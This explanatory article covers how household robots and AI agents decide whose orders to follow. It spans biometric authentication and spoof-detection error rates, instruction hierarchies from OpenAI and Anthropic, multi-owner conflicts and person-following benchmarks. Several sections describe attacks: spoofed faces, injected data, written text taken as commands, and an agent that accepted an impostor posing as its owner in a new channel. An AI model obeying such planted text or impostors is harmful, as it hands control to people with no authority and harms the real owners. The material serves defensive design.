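# How Robots and AI Agents Decide Which Human They Serve

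## What a principal is and how identity is checked

In computing and robotics, a principal is the person or organization that a machine acts for and should take orders from. Older machines rarely had to work out who that was, because whoever stood at the control panel or knew the password gave the orders. Robots and software agents now take instructions in speech, gestures and typed text, which anybody nearby can produce. They therefore need a way to tell whose instructions count and whether the person giving them is who they seem to be.

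Suppose a household robot can hear four people: the homeowner who bought it and set it up, her child who lives there, a weekend guest, and a stranger at the front door talking through the intercom. Any of them can say "open the door", and the microphone picks up the same words each time. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes the point that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label may all reach a robot as language, yet should not carry the same authority.

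The homeowner is a principal for nearly everything. The child and the guest are principals for some things, such as asking for a glass of water. The stranger is a bystander, meaning a person the machine can see or hear who has no authority to direct it. Researchers who study how people and robots interact often use "bystander" more loosely, for anyone present but not directly involved. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), an experiment on a robot tutor whose remarks other people might overhear, uses the word in this looser sense. A stranger talking with the robot at the front door is a bystander only in the first sense, because they are directly involved but have no right to give it orders.

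"Principal" is an old legal term. In law, an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and outsiders, and disputes are usually about whether the agent had that authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that principals who want to escape liability typically argue that the agent never had it or went beyond it. The argument can fail if the principal's own words or conduct led the outsider to rely on the agent, which lawyers call ostensible authority. A household robot is in the agent's position, but it has to check whether the person instructing it is its principal.

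In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. *AuthorityLens* (2026) uses almost the same definition for systems built on language models, where a principal can be a person or a model as long as its contributions can be traced to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, adds the idea of service by defining principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. If Claude translates between two people, the one who asked for the translation is a principal and the other is not, though both talk to it. Similarly, a guest with permission to ask a home robot for towels is a principal in Saltzer and Schroeder's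 sense, but the robot still works for the homeowner.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Identification means working out which known person someone is. Authentication means checking whether someone is who they claim to be. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated person may order a given action. People confuse the three in conversation and in some product descriptions, but each can fail while the others work.

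Identification can fail even when the other checks work. If a homeowner is hoarse with a cold, the robot's software may label her voice as a guest's. She then says who she is and types her PIN. The PIN check confirms her claim, and the list of permissions lets her open the back door. In this case the error causes only some delay and annoyance, but a wrong label can do more damage where the robot speaks freely to people it recognises. Under *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social behaviour in home robots, a robot should change what it discloses, as well as what it does, according to who is asking.

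Authentication fails if the child has watched her mother type the PIN and now types it herself. The camera correctly labels her as the child, but the PIN software doesn't use that label and accepts the PIN as proof that she is the homeowner. The permissions are also correct, since the homeowner is allowed to switch on the oven.

Authorisation can fail even after the robot has recognised the guest and the guest's phone has proved the guest's identity. Suppose the homeowner has closed her study to visitors, but the robot fetches a folder from it for the guest because whoever wrote the permissions gave every adult in the house the same rights. Tsai and colleagues use a similar case to argue that the robot should treat a guest's request to enter a closed room as a proposed task, not as a change to the homeowner's rule.

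Many household products seem to lack this last check. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 86 smart-home products and found documented support for several users or for roles with different rights in 28 of them, about a third. The true share may be higher, since the review counted only what manufacturers document. One example gives "family members" broad rights and guests limited access, which would not separate the homeowner from the child. For robots, *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, describes research on access control in the home as quite limited and warns that one relative may change the robot's settings without another noticing.

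### From enrolment to action

A robot that checks faces goes through roughly this sequence:

1. At enrolment, the homeowner stands in front of the camera and the software stores a reference made from her face. If someone enrols the guest under her name, everything afterwards goes wrong.
2. Later, somebody gives an order and the camera takes a reading of the face in front of it.
3. The software compares the reading with the reference and produces a match score, which is higher the more alike they are.
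4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the person as the homeowner.
5. It looks up whether the homeowner may order this action.
6. The robot acts, or refuses.

Many systems also run a spoof check between the camera and the comparison, to make sure that the face is a real one.

The threshold exists because light, angle, glasses and tiredness all change the score, so no two readings of one face are identical. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on proving identity to online services, distinguishes two resulting error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons with the wrong person that produce a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons with the right person that fail to match.

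Raising the threshold for a face match blocks more impostors but also rejects the homeowner more often. Suppose the homeowner gives 100 orders, other people give another 100, and the software scores each face from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches hers. With a threshold of 60, the software rejects 2 of her orders and accepts 9 of theirs. If the manufacturer raises the threshold to 80, the software accepts only 1 of theirs but rejects 14 of hers. No threshold can eliminate both errors if any impostor scores as high as the homeowner's lowest score. A better camera or better comparison software can separate the two groups of scores, which changing the threshold cannot do.

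NIST prioritizes keeping impostors out. It requires a false match rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group, but only recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The reasoning is that a rejected owner can try again or prove her identity another way.

If a robot watched a room all day and compared 500 glimpses of other people's faces with the homeowner's reference every day, that rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a false match about every twenty days. The rate also covers only what testers call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces. It doesn't measure how often the software would accept a picture of the homeowner.

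### Kinds of proof

Security engineers sort proofs of identity, or factors, into something a person knows (a password or PIN), something they have (a phone or smart card) and something they are (a face, fingerprint or way of walking). *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Factor Authentication* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025) gives the usual reason for combining factors: an attacker who has defeated one still has to defeat another, independent one. Two PINs would not provide this protection, because both are things a person knows, and someone who overhears one may well overhear the other.

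Each kind has its own weakness in a house. Anyone in the room can overhear a PIN spoken aloud and use it later. The child can pick up the homeowner's phone. A face is hard to borrow, but Ganmati and colleagues point out that nobody can replace a leaked biometric trait the way they would change a password. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the person holds, and it forbids voice comparison. A robot that unlocks the door because a voice sounds like the homeowner's has therefore not authenticated the speaker by NIST's standard.

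Recognising a phone owner's face also does not show that she meant to approve anything, because the front camera may capture it while she is doing something else. NIST discusses this problem as authentication intent, and wants an explicit act as well, such as pressing a button. A household robot has the same problem constantly, because it may correctly recognise the homeowner while the guest beside her is the one speaking.

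### What a spoof detector's error rate measures

In a presentation attack, someone presents a sensor with a false face, voice or other trait, using something like a photograph, a mask or a recording. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection, is the automatic detection of such attacks. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing PAD, defines one error rate for attacks that are classified as genuine and another for genuine presentations that are classified as attacks.

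The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the detector passes as genuine. If a tester holds up printed photographs 50 times and the detector passes them 3 times, the APCER for those photographs is 3/50, or 6%. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks. If members of the household stand in front of the camera 200 times and the detector rejects them 4 times, the BPCER is 4/200, or 2%.

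The words "of one kind" matter because an average across all kinds can hide a complete failure on one. ISO/IEC gives the example of two detectors tested on ten kinds of fake, with 100 attempts for each. One detector catches 90% of the attacks overall, but it catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The other catches 85% of every kind. The first detector has the better average, yet anyone who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time.

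Neither figure is the rate at which attackers get in. A mask that passes for living skin must still look like the homeowner. Suppose a tester presents 100 masks, the detector passes 20, and the comparison software matches 8 of those 20 to her. The APCER is 20%, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded. ISO/IEC calls this second figure the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), and measures it on the whole system:

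IAPAR = APCER × the share of undetected attacks that also match

This holds when the same attacks go through both checks. *Introduction to presentation attack detection*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, defines a match rate as the share of attacks that match the victim when the system looks only at the match. Multiplying the APCER by a match rate from a separate test gives the right IAPAR only if fooling the detector and fooling the comparison are independent, and there is little reason to expect that. A sharp photograph of the homeowner might match nearly every time, making the APCER and the IAPAR almost equal, while a lifelike mask of somebody else might fool the detector but match nobody.

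IAPAR measures how often a single spoofing attempt succeeds, but an attacker can try more than once. NIST recommends an IAPAR below 7% in testing and allows ten failed attempts in a row before a delay if the system's spoof detection meets its requirements. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 52% chance of getting in within ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The attempts are probably not independent, because a fake that has failed once will tend to fail again, but a low IAPAR still offers little protection without a limit on retries. Authorisation determines what an accepted attacker can do, so someone who passes for the child should get only what the child may ask for.

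### How a false principal gains control

"Principal hijacking" can describe any attack that makes a machine treat the attacker as its principal. The nearest established term is "agent hijacking", used in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which concerns software agents built on AI models. There are at least three ways to make a machine accept a false principal, and a defence against one may not work against another.

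In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the robot's camera a fake face or plays a fake voice to its microphone. The sensor works properly and records what it is given. The ISO/IEC testing standard covers only these attacks at the capture device, so a good result does not show whether the rest of the system is secure.

An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it. In remote face recognition, for example, the system receives images from a substitute for the physical camera that would capture the user's face in a genuine session (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025). *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) marks presentation and injection attacks at different points on a diagram of a biometric system. A presentation attack requires access to the space in front of the lens, whereas an injection attack on a household robot would require some control over its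 software or connections. Either attack could use AI-generated likenesses. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists the use of such material to forge a human owner's identity among the threats to networked agents.

Detectors for the two attacks overlap somewhat, since an injected face may carry the same signs of fakery as one shown to a camera. Testing standards are less developed for injection attacks. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* was still a working draft in mid-2026. Early that year, Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reported an industry estimate that the standard would take almost two more years to mature.

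The remaining route is to put written orders where the robot will read them, which requires no false face or voice. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports on "command hijacking", in which a robot takes writing in its surroundings as an order. In the household, a robot could obey the text on a parcel as if the homeowner had spoken it. Even the most accurate face recognition would not help, because the robot doesn't check anyone's face before acting on the text.

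*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a principal hierarchy more formally, as a strict ranking of the sources of instructions, p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ … ≻ pₙ, in which the higher source prevails in a conflict. Input from the agent's surroundings belongs at the bottom, but according to the survey, most agents implicitly treat it as highly trusted, an error the survey calls principal trust inversion. Whether the ranking should be strict is debatable, and Anthropic says that its own is not. There is less disagreement about ranking stray text low. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information rather than commands, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

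Stating a rule in a model's input is weaker than enforcing it. Tsai and colleagues note that a rule placed at the start of a robot model's text input has no protected authority over later requests. One remedy is a provenance label, which records the channel through which information reached the machine and is stored where that information cannot alter it. The machine must still check identity again whenever the channel changes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a trial of live software agents, an agent detected an impostor posing as its owner in one chat channel by checking the account's user ID, but accepted the same impostor in a new private channel.

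## Who should be allowed to command a robot

A robot that can recognise everyone in the house still needs rules about whose instructions to follow, and on which matters. Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a way to build such rules into household robots. Their position paper gives reasons for ranking instructions, but it includes no experiments and so offers no evidence that a robot would keep to the ranking.

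### Keeping the homeowner's rule apart from the guest's request

The robots considered here run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Suppose the homeowner has said "keep out of the study", and a guest now says "fetch the blue folder from the study". The model receives both sentences as language, and most VLAs have no separate place for a rule that limits what other people may ask the robot to do.

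Putting the homeowner's rule in a system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation with a chat assistant, would not give it protected authority. Tsai and colleagues point out that this is true even in VLAs that have inherited chat-style templates from the language models inside them. A system prompt also doesn't settle who may set or lift a rule. If the homeowner's daughter says the study is open again, the robot has to determine whether she is entitled to decide that.

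The proposed alternative is an *embodied instruction hierarchy*, which gives the model the rule and the task through different inputs. The protection input contains what the robot must preserve, who set that requirement, and the limits on changing it. The task input contains the current user's request. In the example, the homeowner's ban goes into the protection input with a note that only she may lift it. The guest can still ask for things from other rooms. The request for the folder conflicts with the ban, so the robot can decline it or ask the homeowner.

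Warning labels are treated differently. A "hot surface" sticker gives the robot useful information, so it may activate a protection or make one more specific, but it may not rewrite one. This seems right, because a false warning usually wastes some time, whereas if a sticker could relax a rule, anyone with a pen could open the study.

The two inputs could have separate encoders or carry different tags inside the model, while a program outside it would check who is allowed to change a protection. Tsai and colleagues borrow the outside check from CaMeL, a design for software agents that separates trusted control from untrusted data. They leave open whether a VLA would still treat the two inputs differently after further training, over a long interaction, or when it turns text into movement, so the outside check looks like the more dependable part of the proposal. Language-model agents have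 obeyed people who were not their owners even when they had identified the owner. Some prototypes require a signed order for each action so that they don't rely on the model's judgement.

Exceptions also have to be narrow. If the homeowner lets the guest into the study once, that shouldn't open the medicine cabinet too.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, reach a similar position from a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences. In their view, many attacks work because harmless-looking content receives authority that it should not have. They want every item of information in a robot to carry its source, the identity behind it, its level of authorisation, a timestamp, evidence that nobody has altered it, and the scope of what it may influence. Applied to the household, such labels might work like this:

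| What reaches the robot | Source | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep out of the study" | Homeowner, authenticated | Set or lift the ban | Switch off the manufacturer's safety limits |
| "Fetch the folder from the study" | Guest, recognised | Propose a task | Lift the ban |
| "Hot surface" | Sticker, author unknown | Make the robot more careful | Give an order |
| "The study is open again" | Another robot | Prompt a check | Change the robot's records unchecked |

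A label is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. If the robot mistakes an impostor for the homeowner, every later component will receive the order labelled "homeowner, authenticated" and give it more weight than an unlabelled one. If the robot stores the order in memory, the mistake can also persist for a long time, which is why the timestamp is useful.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

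The companies that make language models have already published rankings of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts instructions into six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set, which may vary with the product or the user's age.
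3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that a user can override without saying so, just by the context of a request.
6. No authority: the model's own earlier messages, the output of its tools, quoted text, and images.

When instructions conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence. Material at the lowest level, which would include writing on a parcel, can inform the model but can't direct it unless someone at a higher level gives it authority.

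OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The order of command seems to be the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level rules. However, the rule about controlling and communicating side effects moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. This could matter for robots because their side effects can be physical, such as spilling a pan of hot oil on a kitchen floor.

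OpenAI defends the chain of command by arguing that if it trained models to choose which orders to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. This argument supports following people's instructions, but it doesn't help a model choose between two people at the same level.

The usual problem for a robot in a house is choosing whose order to follow. If a manufacturer built a robot on an OpenAI model, the manufacturer would be the developer and everybody who talked to the robot would, by default, be a user. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If the homeowner tells the robot at nine to stay out of the study, and a guest asks it at noon to fetch a folder from there, the guest's order takes precedence. The manufacturer could prevent this by passing the homeowner's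 rules to the model as developer instructions, but its own software would then have to identify the homeowner. OpenAI leaves that to the application, which assigns each message a role before passing it to the model.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists three kinds of principal, in roughly descending order of trust: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. It fits a household better than OpenAI's levels do because it allows for several users with different powers. An operator can tell Claude that one user directs the design of a project while another controls its budget. A robot maker could likewise put the homeowner in charge of the doors and let the child ask for snacks. The maker would still have to tell Claude which of them was talking.

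The constitution also may not fully apply to a robot. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Customers must follow a separate set of rules, the usage policy. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced added controls, in force since 12 November, for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

Both companies rank people mainly by their place in the supply chain: the firm that trained the model, then the firm that built the product, then whoever is using it. A family also needs a ranking among the users themselves, and both companies rely on the firm that built the product to provide it.

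### Robot constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind generated rules for robots. Software edited hazards into ordinary photographs from homes and offices, then prompted a model for instructions that would be good or bad in each scene and for rules to prevent the bad ones. Another step merged thousands of rules into constitutions of various lengths. A robot's model receives the constitution at the start of its input and judges whether an instruction violates it. With the best constitution, the model's judgements agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time.

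The examples the researchers print mostly cover what a robot should do and describe the people it should listen to only in general terms. Isaac Asimov's Second Law, which they include for comparison, requires obedience to "human beings", so it would cover the stranger at the intercom. Under one generated constitution, the robot must follow instructions carefully and ask "users or supervisors" about any that are unclear. Another forbids the robot to follow harmful orders, even from "an authority figure". The word "supervisor" implies some ranking, but these extracts give the robot no way to tell who holds the position.

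This may result from the method, because a typical test question includes a context, an instruction and sometimes an image, but no separate field for who gave the instruction. A system that learns from such questions sees many examples involving hazards like chainsaws and hot stoves, but few in which a guest gives an instruction that a guest has no right to give.

Sermanet and colleagues insist that humans have the final say and suggest that new users add and remove rules to suit their surroundings. That is sensible for a hospital with a safety officer, but in a shared house anyone who can edit the constitution controls the robot, which raises the question that Tsai and colleagues started with. The constitution also sits in the model's prompt, where its rules have no protected authority. Sermanet and colleagues accept that a constitution needs a secure system around it. They have sketched,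 but not built, an independent "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body.

### Several people with a fair claim

Ranking owners above guests doesn't help when two adults own the house together and disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem mathematically.

An assistance game is a model of a robot that serves a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. The person knows her own payoff from each outcome. The robot begins with a range of possibilities, learns from her behaviour, and picks the action with the best expected payoff for her. Fickinger and colleagues extended the game to N people whose payoffs may differ widely. The robot now tries to choose the action *a* that maximises the total:

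U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + u_N(a)

A robot that serves several people has to infer each person's preferences from what that person says or does. Because they all know the robot is watching, they have a reason to mislead it.

Suppose a robot has one free hour and can cook, tidy or do laundry. It asks two people to score each option from 0 to 10 and picks the highest total. Their honest scores are:

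| | Cook | Tidy | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 3 |

The robot should tidy. But if Anna claims that tidying is worth 0 to her, the total for tidying drops to 6 and the robot cooks instead. She gains 3 points and Ben loses 4. Ben can exaggerate too, and once both do so, the scores no longer show how strongly either of them feels.

A better scoring rule will not fully remove the incentive to lie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any non-random procedure with at least three possible outcomes either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards somebody for misstating what they want. In a house, the "dictator" would be a single fixed owner. If the robot obeys only Anna, she has no reason to lie to it, and Ben's lies have no effect. This gives the one-owner rule a theoretical advantage, although it leaves Ben with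 no say over the robot.

Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way to discourage people from misleading the robot. In their version of the game, people first do some of the work themselves and the robot learns from what they choose, so anyone who wants to mislead it has to spend time on something they like less. In a second paper that year, they proved that honest behaviour becomes everyone's best strategy if people obtain a large enough share of the total reward through their own work.

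A simplified calculation shows what "large enough" can mean. Say that pretending costs Anna *c* points for each hour she works and gains her *g* points for each hour the robot works. If she works *m* hours and the robot *n*, pretending doesn't pay when

m × c > n × g

With c = 2, g = 3 and a robot that works 10 hours, Anna would have to work more than 15 hours herself for the condition to hold. People buy household robots to work less than that. If they direct the robot by talking to it, they lose nothing by making a false statement, so c is close to zero and the condition fails however long they work.

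The game also takes the list of N people as given. It doesn't specify whether the weekend guest belongs on it, or whether a child's wishes should weigh as much as a parent's. If the robot mistook an impostor for a member of the household, the impostor would get a full share of influence over the total.

### What household members want

Surveys show that people have fairly definite views about who should be allowed to give commands, and which ones. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 425 people online about 22 capabilities of smart-home devices, such as playing music, unlocking a door or ordering goods. It covered six kinds of people who might use them: a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Participants said whether a given person should be able to use a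 given capability always, never or sometimes. Those who chose "sometimes" explained what it depended on.

Answers varied sharply between capabilities of the same device. Someone might let a visitor ask a voice assistant for music but not let the visitor shop with it. He and colleagues concluded that permission should attach to each capability instead of to the whole device. They also worked out defaults that would suit most participants:

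- Anyone at home may adjust the lights.
- A spouse may do everything except delete the activity logs, which nobody may do.
- Young children may use devices only under supervision.
- Visitors may use them only while they are in the house.

People in this study therefore based access on both the person and the action, and often on the situation too, such as the time of day, where the person was and who else was nearby. A permission list that records only names would leave out most of these factors.

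People may not bother to set up the access controls they say they want in surveys. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, gave seven households an app with several kinds of access control and followed them for a month. The families made little use of the restrictions, largely because they trusted one another. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, interviewed 18 people in shared smart homes and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. If households leave a robot's default settings alone, its principal will often be whoever set it up.

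Comparable figures for robots are hard to find. The smart-home results probably apply broadly, but permissions for each capability are much harder to define for a robot with arms. A smart lock can do two or three things, whereas a robot told to "fetch" could bring a glass of water, a kitchen knife or somebody else's diary, so a useful permission would also have to specify the object and the room.

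### The case for one fixed owner

To avoid these complications, a manufacturer might prefer a robot that obeys only one registered owner. The owner would know she was responsible for whatever it did, there would be one identity to check, and Gibbard's problem would disappear. But the rule works badly in several situations that are likely to arise in a home.

Suppose the owner collapses and a guest tells the robot to unlock the door for an ambulance crew. Under the one-owner rule, the robot refuses. Many hospitals let a doctor without permission open a patient's record in an emergency, and they log this "break-glass" access for review. A robot could likewise accept certain emergency orders from anyone. But a stranger at the intercom can claim an emergency too, and has less to fear from a later review than a doctor who could lose their job. Emergency powers are therefore safest where a false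 alarm does little harm. Anyone could have the robot call an ambulance, while opening the door might need confirmation from the emergency service.

Bystanders should probably be allowed to order a robot to stop, since that is the order they are most likely to need, but the robot should choose how to stop because an abrupt stop can do damage. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. Letting anyone stop a robot also invites misuse, and the attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue include one that abuses safety triggers to keep a robot from working. Still, a robot that stops too often is mostly a nuisance, whereas one that ignores a stop order from a visitor whose hand it has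 trapped could cause a serious injury.

Children need a different arrangement, since a child who lives with a robot will talk to it all day and has reasonable things to ask for. Participants in the study by He and colleagues favoured supervised access, which would let a child give a wider range of commands when a parent is present. This requires the robot to identify two people at once and to be sure that the parent is paying attention.

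When a robot helps care for someone, it may be unclear who its owner should be. Suppose an elderly man lives with a robot his daughter paid for, and a nurse visits each morning to give him his medicine. The daughter could register as owner and let the nurse give the robot commands, but only for medical tasks and only during the visit. The man would then have no authority over the robot in his own house. If he refuses a tablet, the robot shouldn't overrule him merely because his daughter has said he would want it on reflection. Similarly, a passage of OpenAI's revised Spec that Mowshowitz quotes allows the model to help a user reflect, but not to treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one already made. The passage doesn't cover a patient who can no longer understand the choice. In that case, the robot would need to know who has legal authority to decide for him, which it can't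 learn from a face or a voice.

Abuse by a partner is the hardest case for the one-owner rule, because it can happen even when every identity check works perfectly. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) interviewed 89 people, including survivors of partner violence and professionals who help them. Many of the abusers they describe needed no technical skill to monitor and frighten their partners, and did so as authenticated users of ordinary interfaces. A man who registers as a robot's only owner could order it to follow his partner around the house or keep her out of a room, and better face recognition would only confirm more reliably that the order came from him.

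One reply is to set limits that no owner can lift, like OpenAI's root rules, which bind both developers and users. These limits would stop the robot from hurting or confining anyone. They are less useful against surveillance, because the same order to check on someone in the bedroom may come from a worried husband or a controlling one. Another reply is to give every adult resident some rights that the owner can't revoke, such as switching the robot off, seeing who has watched through its camera, and reading its activity log. The log could give a woman evidence of what her partner has ordered, but if he can read it too, it may show him when she left the house and whom she let in.

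## Robot experiments on recognising and following one person

Rules about who may command a robot are of little use unless the robot can tell the people in a room apart and keep track of them as they move. Suppose the homeowner types her PIN and then walks to the kitchen. The robot has to remember which of the people it can see typed the PIN. If it confuses her with a guest on the way, it will give the guest her permissions, even if the guest did nothing to get them.

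The closest evidence comes from research on person-following, in which a robot stays near one chosen person as that person walks around. Nobody in the experiments below tried to impersonate anyone, so the results show how often robots accidentally lose the person they are following or mistake someone else for them.

### How a robot follows someone

A typical system works like this:

1. Software detects every person in the camera image and draws a box around each.
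2. Someone tells the robot whom to follow, by marking one of the boxes or describing the person in words.
3. The software links each box to the most plausible box in the next image, so that the target keeps the same label while moving.
4. The target walks behind a bookcase or another person, and the robot loses sight of them. It predicts where they will reappear and heads there.
5. When people come into view, the software converts each one's image into a list of numbers, called features, that describes their appearance. It compares these with the target's stored features and resumes following if one person matches well enough. This is re-identification.

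Face recognition often can't help with re-identification, because a robot that follows someone mostly sees their back.

Robots have become fairly good at searching for a person they were following and have lost sight of. The robot in *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) first extrapolates the target's movement, then uses a map to work out where they could have gone. Its developers tested it indoors among up to 10 other pedestrians. *RPF-Search* (2025) covers a harder case, in which other people block a corridor for a long time and the robot must decide whether to overtake them. The robot succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario, compared with 34% to 79% for the next-best method.

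In all these experiments, the researchers choose the person the robot should follow. The results therefore show whether a robot can keep following that person, but not whether the person had any right to be followed or obeyed.

### Success rates in simulation and in real crowds

EVT-Bench is a widely used simulated test with 804 scenes and 100 animated people. According to *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026), a robot succeeds if it finishes facing its target from one to three metres away. *TrackWAM* (2026) has the best reported results. Its system succeeded 92.2% of the time with a single target, 84.3% when people who looked and moved like the target were nearby, and 76.1% when the instruction was vague enough that the robot had to work out which person was meant.

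Small differences between systems on this test probably mean little. *TRACE* (2026) reports that the published scoring software carries information over from one episode to the next, and that fixing this shifts scores on the two harder tasks by several percentage points. How well these systems cope with new places is a larger concern. In the unfamiliar scenes of another test, ForkTrack-Bench, the best system, TrackWAM, succeeded in only 49.0% of single-target episodes.

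*Follow-Bench 2.0* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why robots fail. It places a simulated robot in four kinds of scene, each at four levels of difficulty, with 50 episodes per combination. To succeed, the robot must avoid every collision, never lose the target for long, and finish within three metres of them. The best system combined an ordinary tracker and re-identification model with a planner that follows the target's predicted path. It succeeded in 51.6% of episodes when following from behind, but in only 1.4% when it had to walk alongside:

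| Scene | Main difficulty | From behind | Alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street corner | Blocked views, oncoming pedestrians | 95.4% | 1.5% |
| Narrow passage | Queues at a doorway | 86.9% | 0% |
| Open plaza | People crossing in all directions | 25.0% | 4.0% |
| Cluttered park | Tight gaps and crowds that hide the target | 0% | 0% |

Many of these failures had nothing to do with identity. When following from behind, the best system collided with something in nearly a third of episodes, and in about another sixth it lost the target or ended too far away. No system succeeded in the park even at the lowest difficulty, although people who look like the target appear there only at the highest. Ye and colleagues attribute this to re-identification failing after the crowd completely hides the target, combined with the robot having too little room to catch up.

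With a more powerful re-identification model, success slipped to 50.8% and the system's reaction time rose from 42 to 76 milliseconds. All of these results come from simulation, and Ye and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as forecasts for real robots.

For *TPT-Bench*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2025) recorded nine students walking through crowded places such as canteens, markets and metro stations while another person followed with a cart full of sensors. The 48 recordings last about six and a half minutes on average. In a typical one, the student being followed disappears from the camera's view 45 times, and nearly ten other people are visible while the student is gone.

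The best system scored 66.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines how often it found the target with how often its choice was correct. When the researchers raised the threshold for a match until the system made no false identifications, it found the target in only 16.3% of the frames in which the target was visible. This second measure is a little harsh, because a badly placed box around the right person also counts as an error, but it is more relevant for a robot that might obey whoever it has matched. On an older and less crowded set of recordings, the same system scored 99.1 on the first measure and 55.5% on the second.

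Results from a quiet laboratory can therefore look much better than results from a crowd. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a real robot that used the re-identification method CARPE-ID to follow five people over ten runs and 837 metres. The people changed their appearance and walked behind barriers, and the robot found the right person again every time. On TPT-Bench, the better of two versions of CARPE-ID scored 55.3, and it scored 9.8 on the measure that allows no mistakes.

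A home is probably more like the laboratory, since it contains few people. But those people change their clothes every day, and some are related and look alike.

### How one mistake can change the target

Like many such systems, CARPE-ID keeps updating its stored picture of the target, because a single picture would soon go out of date as people take off coats, turn around and walk into darker rooms. But the robot decides for itself which images show the target, so if it picks the wrong person, it starts learning that person's appearance.

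Suppose that with every new image, a robot replaces a tenth of its stored picture of the homeowner. She walks behind a bookcase, and the guest steps out in a similar jumper and scores just above the threshold. After *k* images of the guest, the homeowner's share of the stored picture is:

share = 0.9ᵏ

That is 48% after 7 images and less than 10% after 22. At ten images a second, the robot has almost entirely replaced her with the guest in just over two seconds. When she comes out from behind the bookcase, the guest matches the "homeowner" better than she does. The robot can't detect the error from the match score either, because the score rises as the robot learns more about the guest.

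Real systems are more complicated but share this risk. *Follow Everything* (2025) warns that a robot can "bootstrap in the wrong direction" when a leader's current appearance differs a lot from the older stored features. In the TPT-Bench recordings, a passer-by gets a confidence score of 0.57 while the target is absent, about as high as the target's score on returning. A slightly lower threshold could have started the process described above.

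The TPT-Bench results suggest that stopping updates is not a good remedy. One system's score rose from 46.9 to 58.6 when it also retrained its feature software on the people it had seen. Learning what other people look like seems to help too. A method trained on images of the target and bystanders scored about 11 points higher than CARPE-ID when both used the same feature software.

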